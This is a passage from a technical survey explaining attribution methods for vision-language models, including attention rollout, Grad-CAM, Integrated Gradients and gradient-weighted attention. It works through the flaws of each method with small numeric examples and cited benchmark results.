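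In another account, unusually large weights in early feed-forward layers produce the extreme numbers in a few positions of a token's vector. These make the token's key line up strongly with many queries, so its matching scores are high, while its value vector stays small. In a third account, sinks act as a constant that the network adds to every token. In measurements described in the survey, the sinks' total contribution was nearly the same for all tokens and inputs. The survey also reports an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with such a constant explicitly built into its attention. The extreme numbers and the sinks disappeared, which is good evidence that the sinks had been serving as that constant.

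Image patches seem to start becoming attention sinks before the language model processes them. Fan and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the patches that later become sinks enter the language model with very similar vectors across different images (cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction). The second layer's feed-forward network then turns these vectors to point in almost the same direction as that of the beginning-of-sequence token. When Fan and colleagues made the sinks skip that step, the average benchmark score was 52.8, so this route is not essential to the model's answers.

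The image encoder also has sinks, whose vectors are very long and nearly identical across images. The language model largely ignores these sinks, so a bright patch in the encoder's attention map can have a different cause from one in the language model's.

Being in the background is a weak criterion for identifying sinks, because most patches are in the background. On photographs from the COCO collection, Kang and colleagues found 93.7% of sinks outside the annotated objects, compared with 90.5% of all patches. Filtering out the background would remove most of the useful patches along with the sinks, and would also hide any case in which the model relied on the background.

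Some newer language models have fewer sinks by design. According to Su and colleagues, GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, uses a learned bias that can absorb surplus attention, and Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of attention by a gate that depends on the input. Maps from such models may look cleaner, but the attention weights don't show a gate's effect. If the gate is close to zero, a patch can receive nearly all of a head's attention and contribute almost nothing.

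### When every row of rollout looks the same

Rollout inherits the sinks because it multiplies weights without looking at values. It also has two faults that come from the multiplication itself, and the first concerns how its rows become alike. Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a quantity from probability theory. For a matrix P whose rows each sum to 1, it is

κ(P) = 1 − min_{i,k} Σ_j min(P_ij, P_kj)

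The sum is the overlap between two rows. The coefficient is 1 minus the smallest overlap between any two rows, so it is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair has no overlap.

Their theorem says that a rollout matrix with a small coefficient is close to a matrix with one row repeated throughout. Let R be the rollout matrix for d tokens and v the average of its rows. Then

κ(R) ≤ max_i Σ_j |R_ij − v_j| ≤ 2 · (d − 1)/d · κ(R)

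The middle term is the largest error from replacing a row of R with v. In the earlier example with an answer token and an image token, the answer token's row after two layers is 0.63 for itself and 0.37 for the image, and the image token's row is 0 and 1, so the coefficient is 0.63. After 28 more layers, the rows are roughly (0.03, 0.97) and (0, 1), so the coefficient has fallen to 0.03 and the maps for the two tokens are practically the same.

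Rollout uses the output to be explained only to choose a row. ViLT computes the logits of "glass" and "wood" from the same classification token, so rollout gives both answers the same map at any depth. In a text generator, each word of the answer has its own row and could therefore have its own map. But if the rows are nearly identical, the maps are too, and each map reflects the input and the network in general and depends very little on the word it is supposed to explain.

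The theorem doesn't say that deep networks must end up this way. Biccari and colleagues also derive a bound for a stack of L layers,

κ(R) ≤ ∏ (1 + κ(A_ℓ))/2

where A_ℓ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ, averaged over heads. Every factor is below 1, but the factors can approach 1 with depth, so the product need not go to zero. The decline in the age-prediction networks described earlier, from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20, was an empirical finding.

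Those values are not far above ½ multiplied by itself once per layer, which is 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20. Rollout would produce exactly these numbers if all tokens in a layer attended in the same way, because the rows would then differ only in what each token keeps of itself through the residual connection, and rollout's formula halves that share at every layer. Biccari and colleagues measured only networks for tabular data, so the decline could be much faster or slower in a vision-language model.

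The common row still depends on training. Its summed absolute difference from equal scores for all inputs was about 0.15 in the trained networks and 0.02 in randomly initialised ones. But the row agreed only partly with a gradient-based attribution. On average, the two methods shared between half and about three quarters of their top six variables, and their rank correlation across all 72 variables was close to zero.

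### The drift to the first token

The other fault is rollout's bias towards early tokens in text generators, where the first token keeps any share that reaches it. Suppose every later token sends 20% of its attention to the first token in each layer. After averaging with the identity matrix, 10% of the share that is still elsewhere moves to the first token per layer and 90% remains. After 32 layers, the first token's score is

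1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97

The words and image patches together are left with 3%, or about 0.006% for each of 600 tokens. The 20% figure is conservative, since Su and colleagues cite a finding that in Llama and other widely used models the first token receives the most attention in 98% of heads. If the first token received 60% of the attention in each layer, it would end up with more than 99.99%.

The first token is usually the beginning-of-sequence token, which has the same content for every input and is itself a sink. Rollout can therefore give nearly the whole score to a token that carries no information about the photograph or the question. Deleting its column and rescaling the rest leaves the visual sinks and the bias towards other early tokens in place. Kang and colleagues suggest masking visual sinks to get more reliable maps. Their φ test can identify which patches to mask, whereas choosing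 irrelevant patches by eye would only make the map more plausible.

### What rollout leaves out

Even without sinks or drift, the parts of the network that rollout omits can change the ranking. Because rollout ignores value vectors, it would rank the wall first in the table above. ALTI corrects much of this within the attention step.

Rollout leaves out the feed-forward layers, which can amplify, suppress or combine the information already in a token. In the small model f(v,t) = 2v + t + 3vt, a feed-forward layer could compute the joint term 3vt once a token contains both the image evidence and the text evidence. Rollout would show only how v and t reached that token. The omission may be less serious for image tokens than for text tokens, because Fan and colleagues found that skipping the feed-forward layers for image tokens and the attention among them inside the language model made little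 difference on most standard tasks. But the token that produces the answer still passes through every feed-forward layer.

Finally, rollout's scores are never negative, so a patch that makes "glass" less likely gets credit in the same way as one that makes it more likely. ALTI's scores can't be negative either. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the problem using CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They changed one word or phrase in a caption so that it no longer matched, and drew relevance maps with Chefer and colleagues' method, which weights attention by gradients but keeps only positive scores. The image maps hardly changed, and the wrong word scored about as high as the right one. Parcalabescu and Frank also estimated Shapley values by masking random groups of tokens, which could show that a word lowered the match. They present only a handful of examples,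 but the limitation applies to any method without negative scores, because it has no way to mark evidence against an answer.

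## What does a gradient say about one prediction, and where does it mislead?

Gradient methods differentiate the logit of one answer with respect to the input, so unlike attention rollout, they can produce different maps for "glass" and "wood" and give negative scores. The derivative also passes through every part of the network, including the value vectors and feed-forward layers that rollout leaves out. But it describes only how the logit responds to a very small change in the input, which is often not what people want to know.

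### From a slope to a contribution

The plain gradient map scores each input value by the size of its partial derivative,

S_i = |∂f_c(x) / ∂x_i|

where f_c is the logit of answer c and x_i is one number in the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman drew such maps for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). A pixel has three colour values, and a common choice is to display the largest of their three scores.

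In the small model f(v,t) = 2v + t + 3vt, the derivative is 2 + 3t for the image v and 1 + 3v for the text t. These equal 5 and 4 when both inputs are present (v = t = 1), and 2 and 1 when both are absent (v = t = 0). The derivative for the image depends on whether the text is present, but the gradient at a single point does not show this.

A steep slope does not imply a large contribution. In the function 10a + b, with a = 0.01 and b = 5, a has ten times the slope of b but adds only 0.1 to the output, while b adds 5. Gradient times input corrects for this:

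S_i = x_i · ∂f_c(x) / ∂x_i

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls multiplying the gradient by the input a reasonable starting point, because people who debug linear models already multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. In a linear model without a constant term, these products sum to the output.

At (1,1) in the small model, gradient times input gives scores of 5 and 4, which sum to 9 although the output is 6. Occlusion gave the same scores because f is linear in each input when the other is fixed, so gradient times input equals the drop in output when that input is set to zero. The two methods can differ widely in a network whose output curves or flattens as an input changes.

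A high gradient score can mislead even in a linear model, where the gradient is just the weights. Suppose the tabletop's brightness is a glass signal plus the room's lighting, while the wall's brightness is the lighting alone. A model that subtracts the wall's brightness from the tabletop's recovers the glass signal exactly. The wall's gradient is then as large as the tabletop's, with the opposite sign, even though the lighting is unrelated to the table's material. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and lists gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values among the methods that assign them importance. The wall's score is faithful, since the model does use the wall, but it doesn't mean the wall is evidence of glass.

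### Averaging out the noise

Plain gradient maps often look speckled. This can happen when the output ripples slightly as the input changes. For example, if f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(300x), the ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 3·cos(300x), which swings between −2 and 4. A pixel's gradient could therefore have opposite signs in two nearly identical photographs.

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging in *SmoothGrad* (2017). The method makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

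M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε_i), with ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here M_c is the original map and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that Smilkov and colleagues got sharper maps with σ at about 10–20% of the range of pixel values. In the rippling example, if x runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the noise spans several ripples, so their slopes average to almost zero and the mean slope is about 1, the correct value. With 50 copies, the typical error is still about 0.3 because the individual slopes vary widely.

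SmoothGrad also works on top of other gradient methods. The original paper reports more visually coherent maps from combining the averaging with Integrated Gradients, and also from training the network on noisy images. Visual coherence is a form of plausibility, though. The averaged map describes a blurred version of the network's function, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it slightly less precise as a local attribution. If an answer depends on a fine detail, the added noise can hide that too.

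Averaging signed gradients doesn't change the result in the small model, because the noise has a mean of zero. The average slopes at (1,1) are still 5 and 4, so the scores still include the joint term twice.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, also objected that pixel-gradient maps barely depend on the answer being explained. For their photograph of a cat and a dog, a refined version of the pixel gradient produced nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog".

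Grad-CAM moved the gradient calculation to a late layer of a convolutional network, a type of image model that slides small learned filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where its pattern occurs. An earlier method, CAM, also used these maps, but it worked only in networks that average each map and feed the averages straight into the output layer. Other networks had to be rebuilt and retrained, which raised the error rate of VGG-16, a standard image classifier, from 30.4% to 33.4%.

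Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by obtaining the weight of each feature map from gradients:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂f_c / ∂A^k_ij

L = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · A^k )

A^k is feature map k, Z is the number of positions in it, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weight α_k is the average slope of the logit over all positions in the map. Suppose there are two feature maps, one for glossy surfaces with a weight of 0.5 for the answer "glass", and one for wood grain with a weight of −0.8:

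| Position | Glossy surface | Wood grain | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Bottle | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wooden floor | 0 | 2 | −1.6 | 0 |

The floor counts against "glass", but on the finished map it looks as if it had no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted to show only regions that support the answer, and found that maps without it sometimes covered other objects too.

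The logit in the formula can be any output with a gradient, so the same paper also applied Grad-CAM to image captioning and visual question answering. In a question-answering model, the map changes with the question because the question affects both the logit and its slopes. But the map still scores only image positions, so a bright tabletop might mean that the image supports "glass" whatever the question is, or only in combination with this question.

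The Grad-CAM paper's ImageNet test measures how well the maps locate the labelled object. On VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps missed the object in 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from pixel gradients. This makes the maps more plausible, but it is little evidence of whether the network used the object or its surroundings. The maps are also coarse, with 14 by 14 positions for VGG-16.

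### Integrated Gradients

All the methods so far use slopes at or very near the actual input. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects slopes along the straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the change in input i. For the small model with reference (0,0), the line runs through the points (α, α). The image's slope there is 2 + 3α, which averages 3.5 as α goes from 0 to 1. The text's slope is 1 + 3α, which averages 2.5. Both inputs change by 1, so these averages are also the scores. They sum to 6, the difference between the output at (1,1) and at (0,0). This property, completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus for any function that is smooth enough, including ordinary neural networks.

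In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) gives the usual version, which takes the slope at the end of each step. With one step and a reference of zero, this is the same as gradient times input and gives scores of 5 and 4 here. With 20 steps the scores are 3.575 and 2.575, and with 300 steps they are 3.505 and 2.505. Sundararajan and colleagues say the method takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output shows whether there were enough steps. Here the output changes by 6, so the 20-step sum of 6.15 would suggest using a few more steps.

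Integrated Gradients reaches the correct total by splitting the joint term equally between the image and the text. The image's 3.5 consists of 2 from its own term and 1.5 from the joint term, and the text's 2.5 consists of 1 and 1.5. The scores don't show this split, so the function 3.5v + 2.5t, which has no joint term, gets exactly the same scores. The two models behave differently when either input is missing. With the image alone, the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 3.5. A second-order gradient, the rate at which the image's slope changes with the text, would distinguish them, since it is 3 for the first and 0 for the second.

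Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* that Integrated Gradients fails to capture effects that arise from several features together in vision-language models. In the small model, at least, the scores do include the full joint effect, but it looks like two separate contributions.

The equal split depends on the path. If the path added the image first and then the text, the image would get 2 and the text 4. If it added the text first, the image would get 5 and the text 1. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that every method with completeness and three other properties must follow some path of this kind. They chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and the only one that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values.

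Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding the inputs, are also 3.5 and 2.5 here, but they do not always match Integrated Gradients. If the joint term were 3v²t instead of 3vt, Integrated Gradients would give 2 of the 3 to the image and 1 to the text, while the Shapley value would still give 1.5 to each. For the minimum of two inputs with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it seems somewhat subjective to prefer either result.

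### When the output has stopped rising

The case for following a path is clearest when the network's output has flattened out, or saturated. The standard example of Sundararajan and colleagues is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

at x = 2. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 its slope is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of 0, even though x is the only input and moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients from 0 finds a slope of 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the score is 1.

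Redundant evidence naturally leads to saturation, as when either the tabletop or the bottle is enough to predict "glass". Let a and b stand for the two cues, each equal to 1 when present, and suppose the output is a + b, capped at 1. With both present, a + b is 2, so dimming either slightly has no effect and gradients score both at 0, as does occlusion. Integrated Gradients scores each at ½, because both raise the output early on the path, before it reaches the cap.

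The gradient of 0 at x = 2 is still correct about small changes to x, which don't affect the output there. Integrated Gradients instead measures how the output changes along the path from the reference to the input, so it relies on gradients at the inputs in between. For a photograph and a black reference, these are darker copies of the photograph, which may look unlike anything the network saw in training.

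Another fix keeps the actual input but changes the form of the network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b to rewrite a trained network as the difference of two networks with no negative weights. The pair gives the same output as the original but keeps the separate values of a and b even where the ReLU outputs zero, so an attribution can still use them. On VGG-16, one variant of the method scored 0.938 on a test of whether the highest-scoring point falls on the labelled object, compared with 0.797 for Integrated Gradients. On a pixel-removal test, where higher is also better, it scored only 0.165, compared with 0.262 for Integrated Gradients. Another variant scored 0.300 on pixel removal and 0.836 on the first test. Zimmermann and Loho tested two convolutional image classifiers and no vision-language models.

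### Choosing the reference input

Since the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, an input that equals its reference always scores 0. With a black reference, every black pixel scores 0. If the photograph showed a black cat and the question was "What colour is the cat?", the cat's blackest pixels would get no credit for the answer "black". A white reference fixes this, but then white pixels score 0.

Averaging scores over several references keeps a pixel from scoring zero just because it matches one of them. Suppose a model outputs 1 − x, where x is the pixel's brightness, so a dark pixel is evidence for the answer. A black pixel (x = 0) scores 0 against a black reference and 1 against a white one, for an average of ½. The averaged scores then account for the difference between the model's output and its average output over the references, which is harder to picture than the difference from its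 output on one image.

Even a reference of all zeros is ambiguous, because the image it represents depends on how pixels are stored. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits that produce the same outputs but store pixels differently, one from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. A pixel stored as 0.2 in the first is −0.8 in the second. If the slope is 5, gradient times input gives 1 for the first network and −4 for the second. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros also gave the two networks different maps, because zero is the darkest value in the first and the brightest in the second. The maps agreed when the reference was a black image encoded for each network. The plain gradient also agreed, because it isn't multiplied by the pixel's value. Many vision-language models subtract an average colour from every image, so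 a reference of zeros is a flat image of that colour.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. With two modalities one also has to decide whether to replace both, and in the small model this determines who gets the joint term:

| Reference | Image score | Text score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present, (0,0) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Question kept, (0,1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
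| Image kept, (1,0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. The second measures what the photograph added when the question was already present, so it assigns the whole joint term to the image. It is a sensible choice for checking whether a model used the photograph, but the zero for the text doesn't mean the question was irrelevant.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the reference is close to zero, so that the scores account for nearly the whole output. Current vision-language models often fail this check when the reference removes only the image, because they still produce an answer. The scores then add up to the increase over the output without the image. If the model already gives "glass" a fairly high probability from the question alone, that increase may be small even though the photograph clearly shows a glass table.

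### Pixels and words on one scale

A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can only be swapped for another word in the vocabulary. The network receives each word as a vector, which has 768 numbers in ViLT. The gradient with respect to those numbers describes how the logit responds to tiny changes in the vector, which usually produce vectors that match no word. It can suggest whether replacing the word with another would raise or lower the logit, but a replacement changes the vector much more, and the gradient may not be accurate for a change that large.

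Pixel and word gradients also have different units. Suppose someone multiplied every word vector by 10 and divided by 10 again in the first layer. The network would give the same answers, but the word gradients would be a tenth as large, while the pixel gradients stayed the same. Comparing plain gradients between image and text therefore can't show which modality mattered more. Gradient times input would not change, because the vector grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. Integrated Gradients would not change either, provided the reference is scaled along with the word vectors. Both methods give scores in units of the logit for pixels and words alike.

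Each word's 768 scores still have to be combined into one. Adding them preserves the total but lets positive and negative scores cancel. Taking the length of the score vector prevents cancellation but loses the sign and the total. The two methods can rank words in opposite orders. For example, with two scores per word instead of 768, a word scoring 3 and −3 has a sum of 0 and a length of 4.2, while a word scoring 1 and 1 has a sum of 2 and a length of 1.4.

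Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms*, with models that classify video clips from sound and pictures. They compute gradient times input on the output vectors of each modality's encoder, take the length of the result for each modality, and divide it by the sum of the lengths. Because the attribution stops at the encoders' outputs, it gives each modality's share but doesn't show the contributions of individual pixels or moments of sound.

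On VGGSound, a collection of video clips labelled by sound, Yerramilli and colleagues' standard model had shares of 74% for sound and 26% for pictures. They then added a training penalty that pushed the shares towards equality. This brought the shares to 50% each, while accuracy went from 42.2% to 42.0%. The model may have come to rely more on the pictures without becoming more accurate. Or training may have changed the gradients and the sizes of the vectors, and with them the score, without changing the reliance much. We can't distinguish these explanations from the reported results, which is a reason to be careful with such percentages.

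### The softmax objection

Most of these methods explain a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue that the gradient of a single logit is meaningless on its own. Their proof takes a few lines. Softmax turns the logits f_1, …, f_C into probabilities,

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every input, because each exponential becomes exp(g) · exp(f_i) and the factor exp(g) cancels between the numerator and denominator. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, the new gradient of a logit at a given input can be any vector.

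In the small model, let g = −5v. The logit for "glass" becomes −3v + t + 3vt, and the logits of all other answers also fall by 5v, so the probabilities stay the same. At (1,1) the slope for the image is now −3 + 3 = 0, so gradient times input gives 0 to the image and 4 to the text, compared with 5 and 4 before. Integrated Gradients from (0,0) gives −1.5 and 2.5, compared with 3.5 and 2.5 before. The model's answers are unchanged, but the image now appears to have no effect under gradient times input and to count against the model's answer under Integrated Gradients.

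The same trick works on a full-sized network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, an image classifier, this way and used Grad-CAM to map where the football was in a photograph. The altered network's map kept highlighting the upper left corner when computed from logits, but matched the original network's map when computed from probabilities.

That experiment involved deliberate tampering, but the objection also applies to ordinary networks. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain g. If each answer's logit is the dot product of a weight vector w_i and the network's final vector h, adding one vector u to every w_i adds g = u·h to every logit. Weight decay, a common extra penalty on large weights, partly constrains g because the penalty is smallest when the answers' weight vectors average to zero.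 But this choice of g is only a convention, and a network trained without weight decay can have any g.

Explaining the difference between two logits removes the term g that all the logits share, because it cancels in (f_glass + g) − (f_wood + g). This requires choosing an alternative answer, and the map for "glass rather than wood" may differ from the one for "glass rather than metal". Subtracting the average of all the logits also removes g and avoids that choice, but the average may include thousands of implausible answers.

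Explaining the probability works as well, since g never reaches it. The gradient of its logarithm is

∇ log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

which is the logit's own gradient minus an average over all answers, weighted by their probabilities. With only two possible answers this equals (1 − p_glass) times the gradient of the logit difference. If the logits are 6 and 1, the factor is 0.0067, so the map has the same pattern as the map for the difference but is about 150 times fainter. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can easily dominate such small gradients. They also show that a tiny, rapid ripple added to the loss can change its gradient greatly while leaving the loss almost the same, so moving past the softmax does not make gradients reliable in every respect.

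Faint gradients are less of a problem for Integrated Gradients, because its path usually starts where the probability is low and includes the part where it rises. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for outputs between 0 and 1. For a confident answer, a logit difference is therefore a good target for a plain gradient, while Integrated Gradients can use either a logit difference or a probability.

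Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation for why logit gradients so often look sensible, even if they can be arbitrary. They interpret exp(f_i) as an unscaled estimate of how likely an image is among images of class i, so the logit's gradient points towards more typical images of that class. A map for "glass" might therefore highlight features that pictures labelled "glass" usually contain, whether or not those features distinguish glass from wood.

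Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One extra training term made this implicit estimate fit real images better, and another made it fit worse. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the better-fitting network did well at identifying dispensable pixels, and those from the worse-fitting network did worst. This fits their account, but gradients from the better-fitting network also identified dispensable pixels in the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. A map from another network can't show how the ordinary network reached its prediction, so the test probably measures how well a map identifies background pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all.

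### What a complete score leaves open

For a large group of attribution methods, a positive score does not imply that increasing an input feature would raise the output, nor does a score of zero imply that changing the feature would have no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used way of estimating Shapley values.

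The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. If there are several references, completeness refers to their average output. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also requires that the reference lie, at least some of the time, outside the neighbourhood of the input in question, and that the class of possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

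Suppose someone wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the scores alone. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second kind, and specificity is the probability of correctly recognising the first, each for the least favourable model. Under the conditions above,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip has ½ for both and already reaches this limit, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better than guessing.

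An example with one input, x, shows why. Its reference value is 0 and its actual value is 1. Model A outputs x. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, and is still falling when it passes through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 overall, so completeness requires a score of 1 for x in both models. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. With more inputs, linearity lets one build the same pair of models for any single input without the others affecting its score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score and any local behaviour, some model has both.

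Training may not produce the least favourable model, so their experiments used trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested whether attribution scores could be used to predict if increasing an individual input would raise the output, and if the output responds much to that input at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was near chance. However, the image tests used single pixels, which rarely matter much individually, so they do not show how well the methods would score whole regions or words, which is what people usually want from a vision-language model.

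The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated Gradients satisfies both requirements, and its scores correctly account for how the output differs from the reference. But the scores don't determine what would happen if someone changed the input a little.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to an input, the plain gradient can perfectly separate models that respond to that input from models that hardly do. The gradient's failure on saturation concerns a different question, which is how much of the output an input accounts for. In the saturated example, the gradient correctly shows that a small change to x has no effect, and Integrated Gradients correctly attributes the whole output to x.

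For larger changes, the alternative is to make the change and run the model again. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, n random tries within a distance δ detect a response of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never report a response that isn't there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries on one input give a probability of 92%. Covering ten inputs jointly takes roughly 20,000 tries, because the number grows exponentially with the inputs. Nobody knows a useful value of L for a large vision-language model, so the guarantee itself does not carry over. The procedure does, as long as the question is specific: to find out whether "glass" depends on the bottle, one can alter the bottle in several ways and see whether the answer's lead over "wood" shrinks.

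## What changes when attention is weighted by gradients?

An attention weight shows where a network could have moved information, but not whether the move helped the answer. Chefer and colleagues address this by differentiating the logit with respect to the attention weights instead of the pixels. They then multiply each weight by its derivative to score that connection, just as gradient times input scores a pixel.

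The product takes account of the value vectors, which rollout ignores. A head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors V_j, each multiplied by its weight A_ij, so

∂f_c / ∂A_ij = V_j · g_i

where g_i is the gradient of the logit for answer c with respect to that output. In the earlier example, the wall had a weight of 0.70 and a value vector of length 0.1, and the tabletop had 0.20 and 2.0. If both vectors point in a direction that raises the logit by 1 per unit, the products are 0.07 and 0.40, so the tabletop now ranks first. An attention sink with a tiny value vector gets a tiny score for the same reason. And since g_i depends on the answer, "glass" and "wood" can have different maps.

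### From two heads to one score

The method multiplies each head's attention matrix by its gradient, entry by entry, replaces negative products with zero and averages over the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Suppose a layer has two heads, and the answer token attends to one image patch with these weights and gradients:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
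| Gradient | −2 | 5 | |
| Product | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Product, negatives dropped | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Plain averaging, as in rollout, gives the patch a score of 0.35, mostly because the first head attends to it strongly. The signed products average −0.35, so for small changes the patch counts against the answer overall. The method gives 0.25, which makes the patch appear to support the answer.

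Dropping negatives before averaging would also give 0.25 if the first head ignored the patch completely, so the map doesn't show whether a patch contains strong evidence against the answer or none. Averaging first and then dropping negatives would give 0, which still hides the evidence against the answer but doesn't turn it into support.

### Updating the four maps

For a dual-stream model such as LXMERT, the weighted matrices update the four running maps described earlier, which start as identity matrices within a modality and at zero between modalities. The method goes through the network from the first layer to the last. For a self-attention step in stream s, with q as the other stream, the updates are

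R_ss ← R_ss + Ā · R_ss

R_sq ← R_sq + Ā · R_sq

The first line is rollout's step without the halving. The second accounts for information the tokens have already received from the other stream. If the word "table" has received information from the tabletop and the classification token then attends to "table", the tabletop gets a score in the classification token's row.

In a cross-attention step, tokens in s draw on tokens in q, and the updates are

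R_sq ← R_sq + R̄_ssᵀ · Ā · R̄_qq

R_ss ← R_ss + Ā · R_qs

The first line credits the objects that a word attends to, along with anything those objects had absorbed from other objects. The second covers content that returns to its own stream, as when a word attends to an object that already contains information from the question. The transposed factor is harder to justify. In the classification token's row, it adds the objects attended to by words that had drawn on the classification token, whereas one would expect it to add the objects attended to by words that the classification token had drawn on.

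The bars mark a normalisation. Weighting by gradients usually makes the accumulated scores small compared with the 1s on the diagonal, so Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, divide each row by its sum and add the identity back. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and everything attention has added to it.

Normalisation can change the ranking. Suppose the tabletop's token already contains a small contribution from the bottle, scored at 0.02, and the bottle's token has a score of 0.02 for attending to itself. The classification token then attends to the tabletop with a weighted score of 0.25 and to the bottle with 0.05. Leaving the text factor aside, without normalisation the tabletop scores 0.25 and the bottle scores 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.02, or about 0.06. Normalisation raises both values of 0.02 to 1, so the bottle scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35 and ranks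 above the tabletop.

In the final text-to-text map, the classification token's row contains the scores for the words, and in the final text-to-image map, its row contains the scores for the objects. A single-stream model needs only the first rule and one map, in which the classification token's row covers both words and patches. In the object detector DETR, each detected object has its own row.

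These scores are not shares of the logit, because the gradient for a weight in an early layer already includes the effect of every later layer, and the update rules then multiply it by the later layers' gradients again. Even the scale of the logits can therefore affect the ranking. Suppose the answer token draws on patch A directly, with a weighted score of 0.3, and on patch B through another token, in two steps of 0.5 each, which gives B a score of 0.25. If all logits were multiplied by 10, the model would choose the same answers, but A would score 3 and B would score 25.

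### The 2021 tests

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on two vision-language models, LXMERT and the single-stream VisualBERT, with 10,000 random questions from VQA. They removed the tokens of one modality in order of score, left the other modality intact, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The area should be small when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first and large when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first. They also ran the test on the image classifier ViT.

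One of the methods they compared was their own predecessor. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, had also multiplied by gradients and dropped negative products, but in place of the attention weights they used scores from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method explained below. Another, "partial LRP", followed *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which stops the same kind of propagation at the attention heads. The areas for LXMERT and ViT were:

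| Method | LXMERT objects, highest first | LXMERT objects, lowest first | LXMERT words, highest first | LXMERT words, lowest first | ViT, highest first | ViT, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 | 17.32 | 54.61 |
| 2020 method | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
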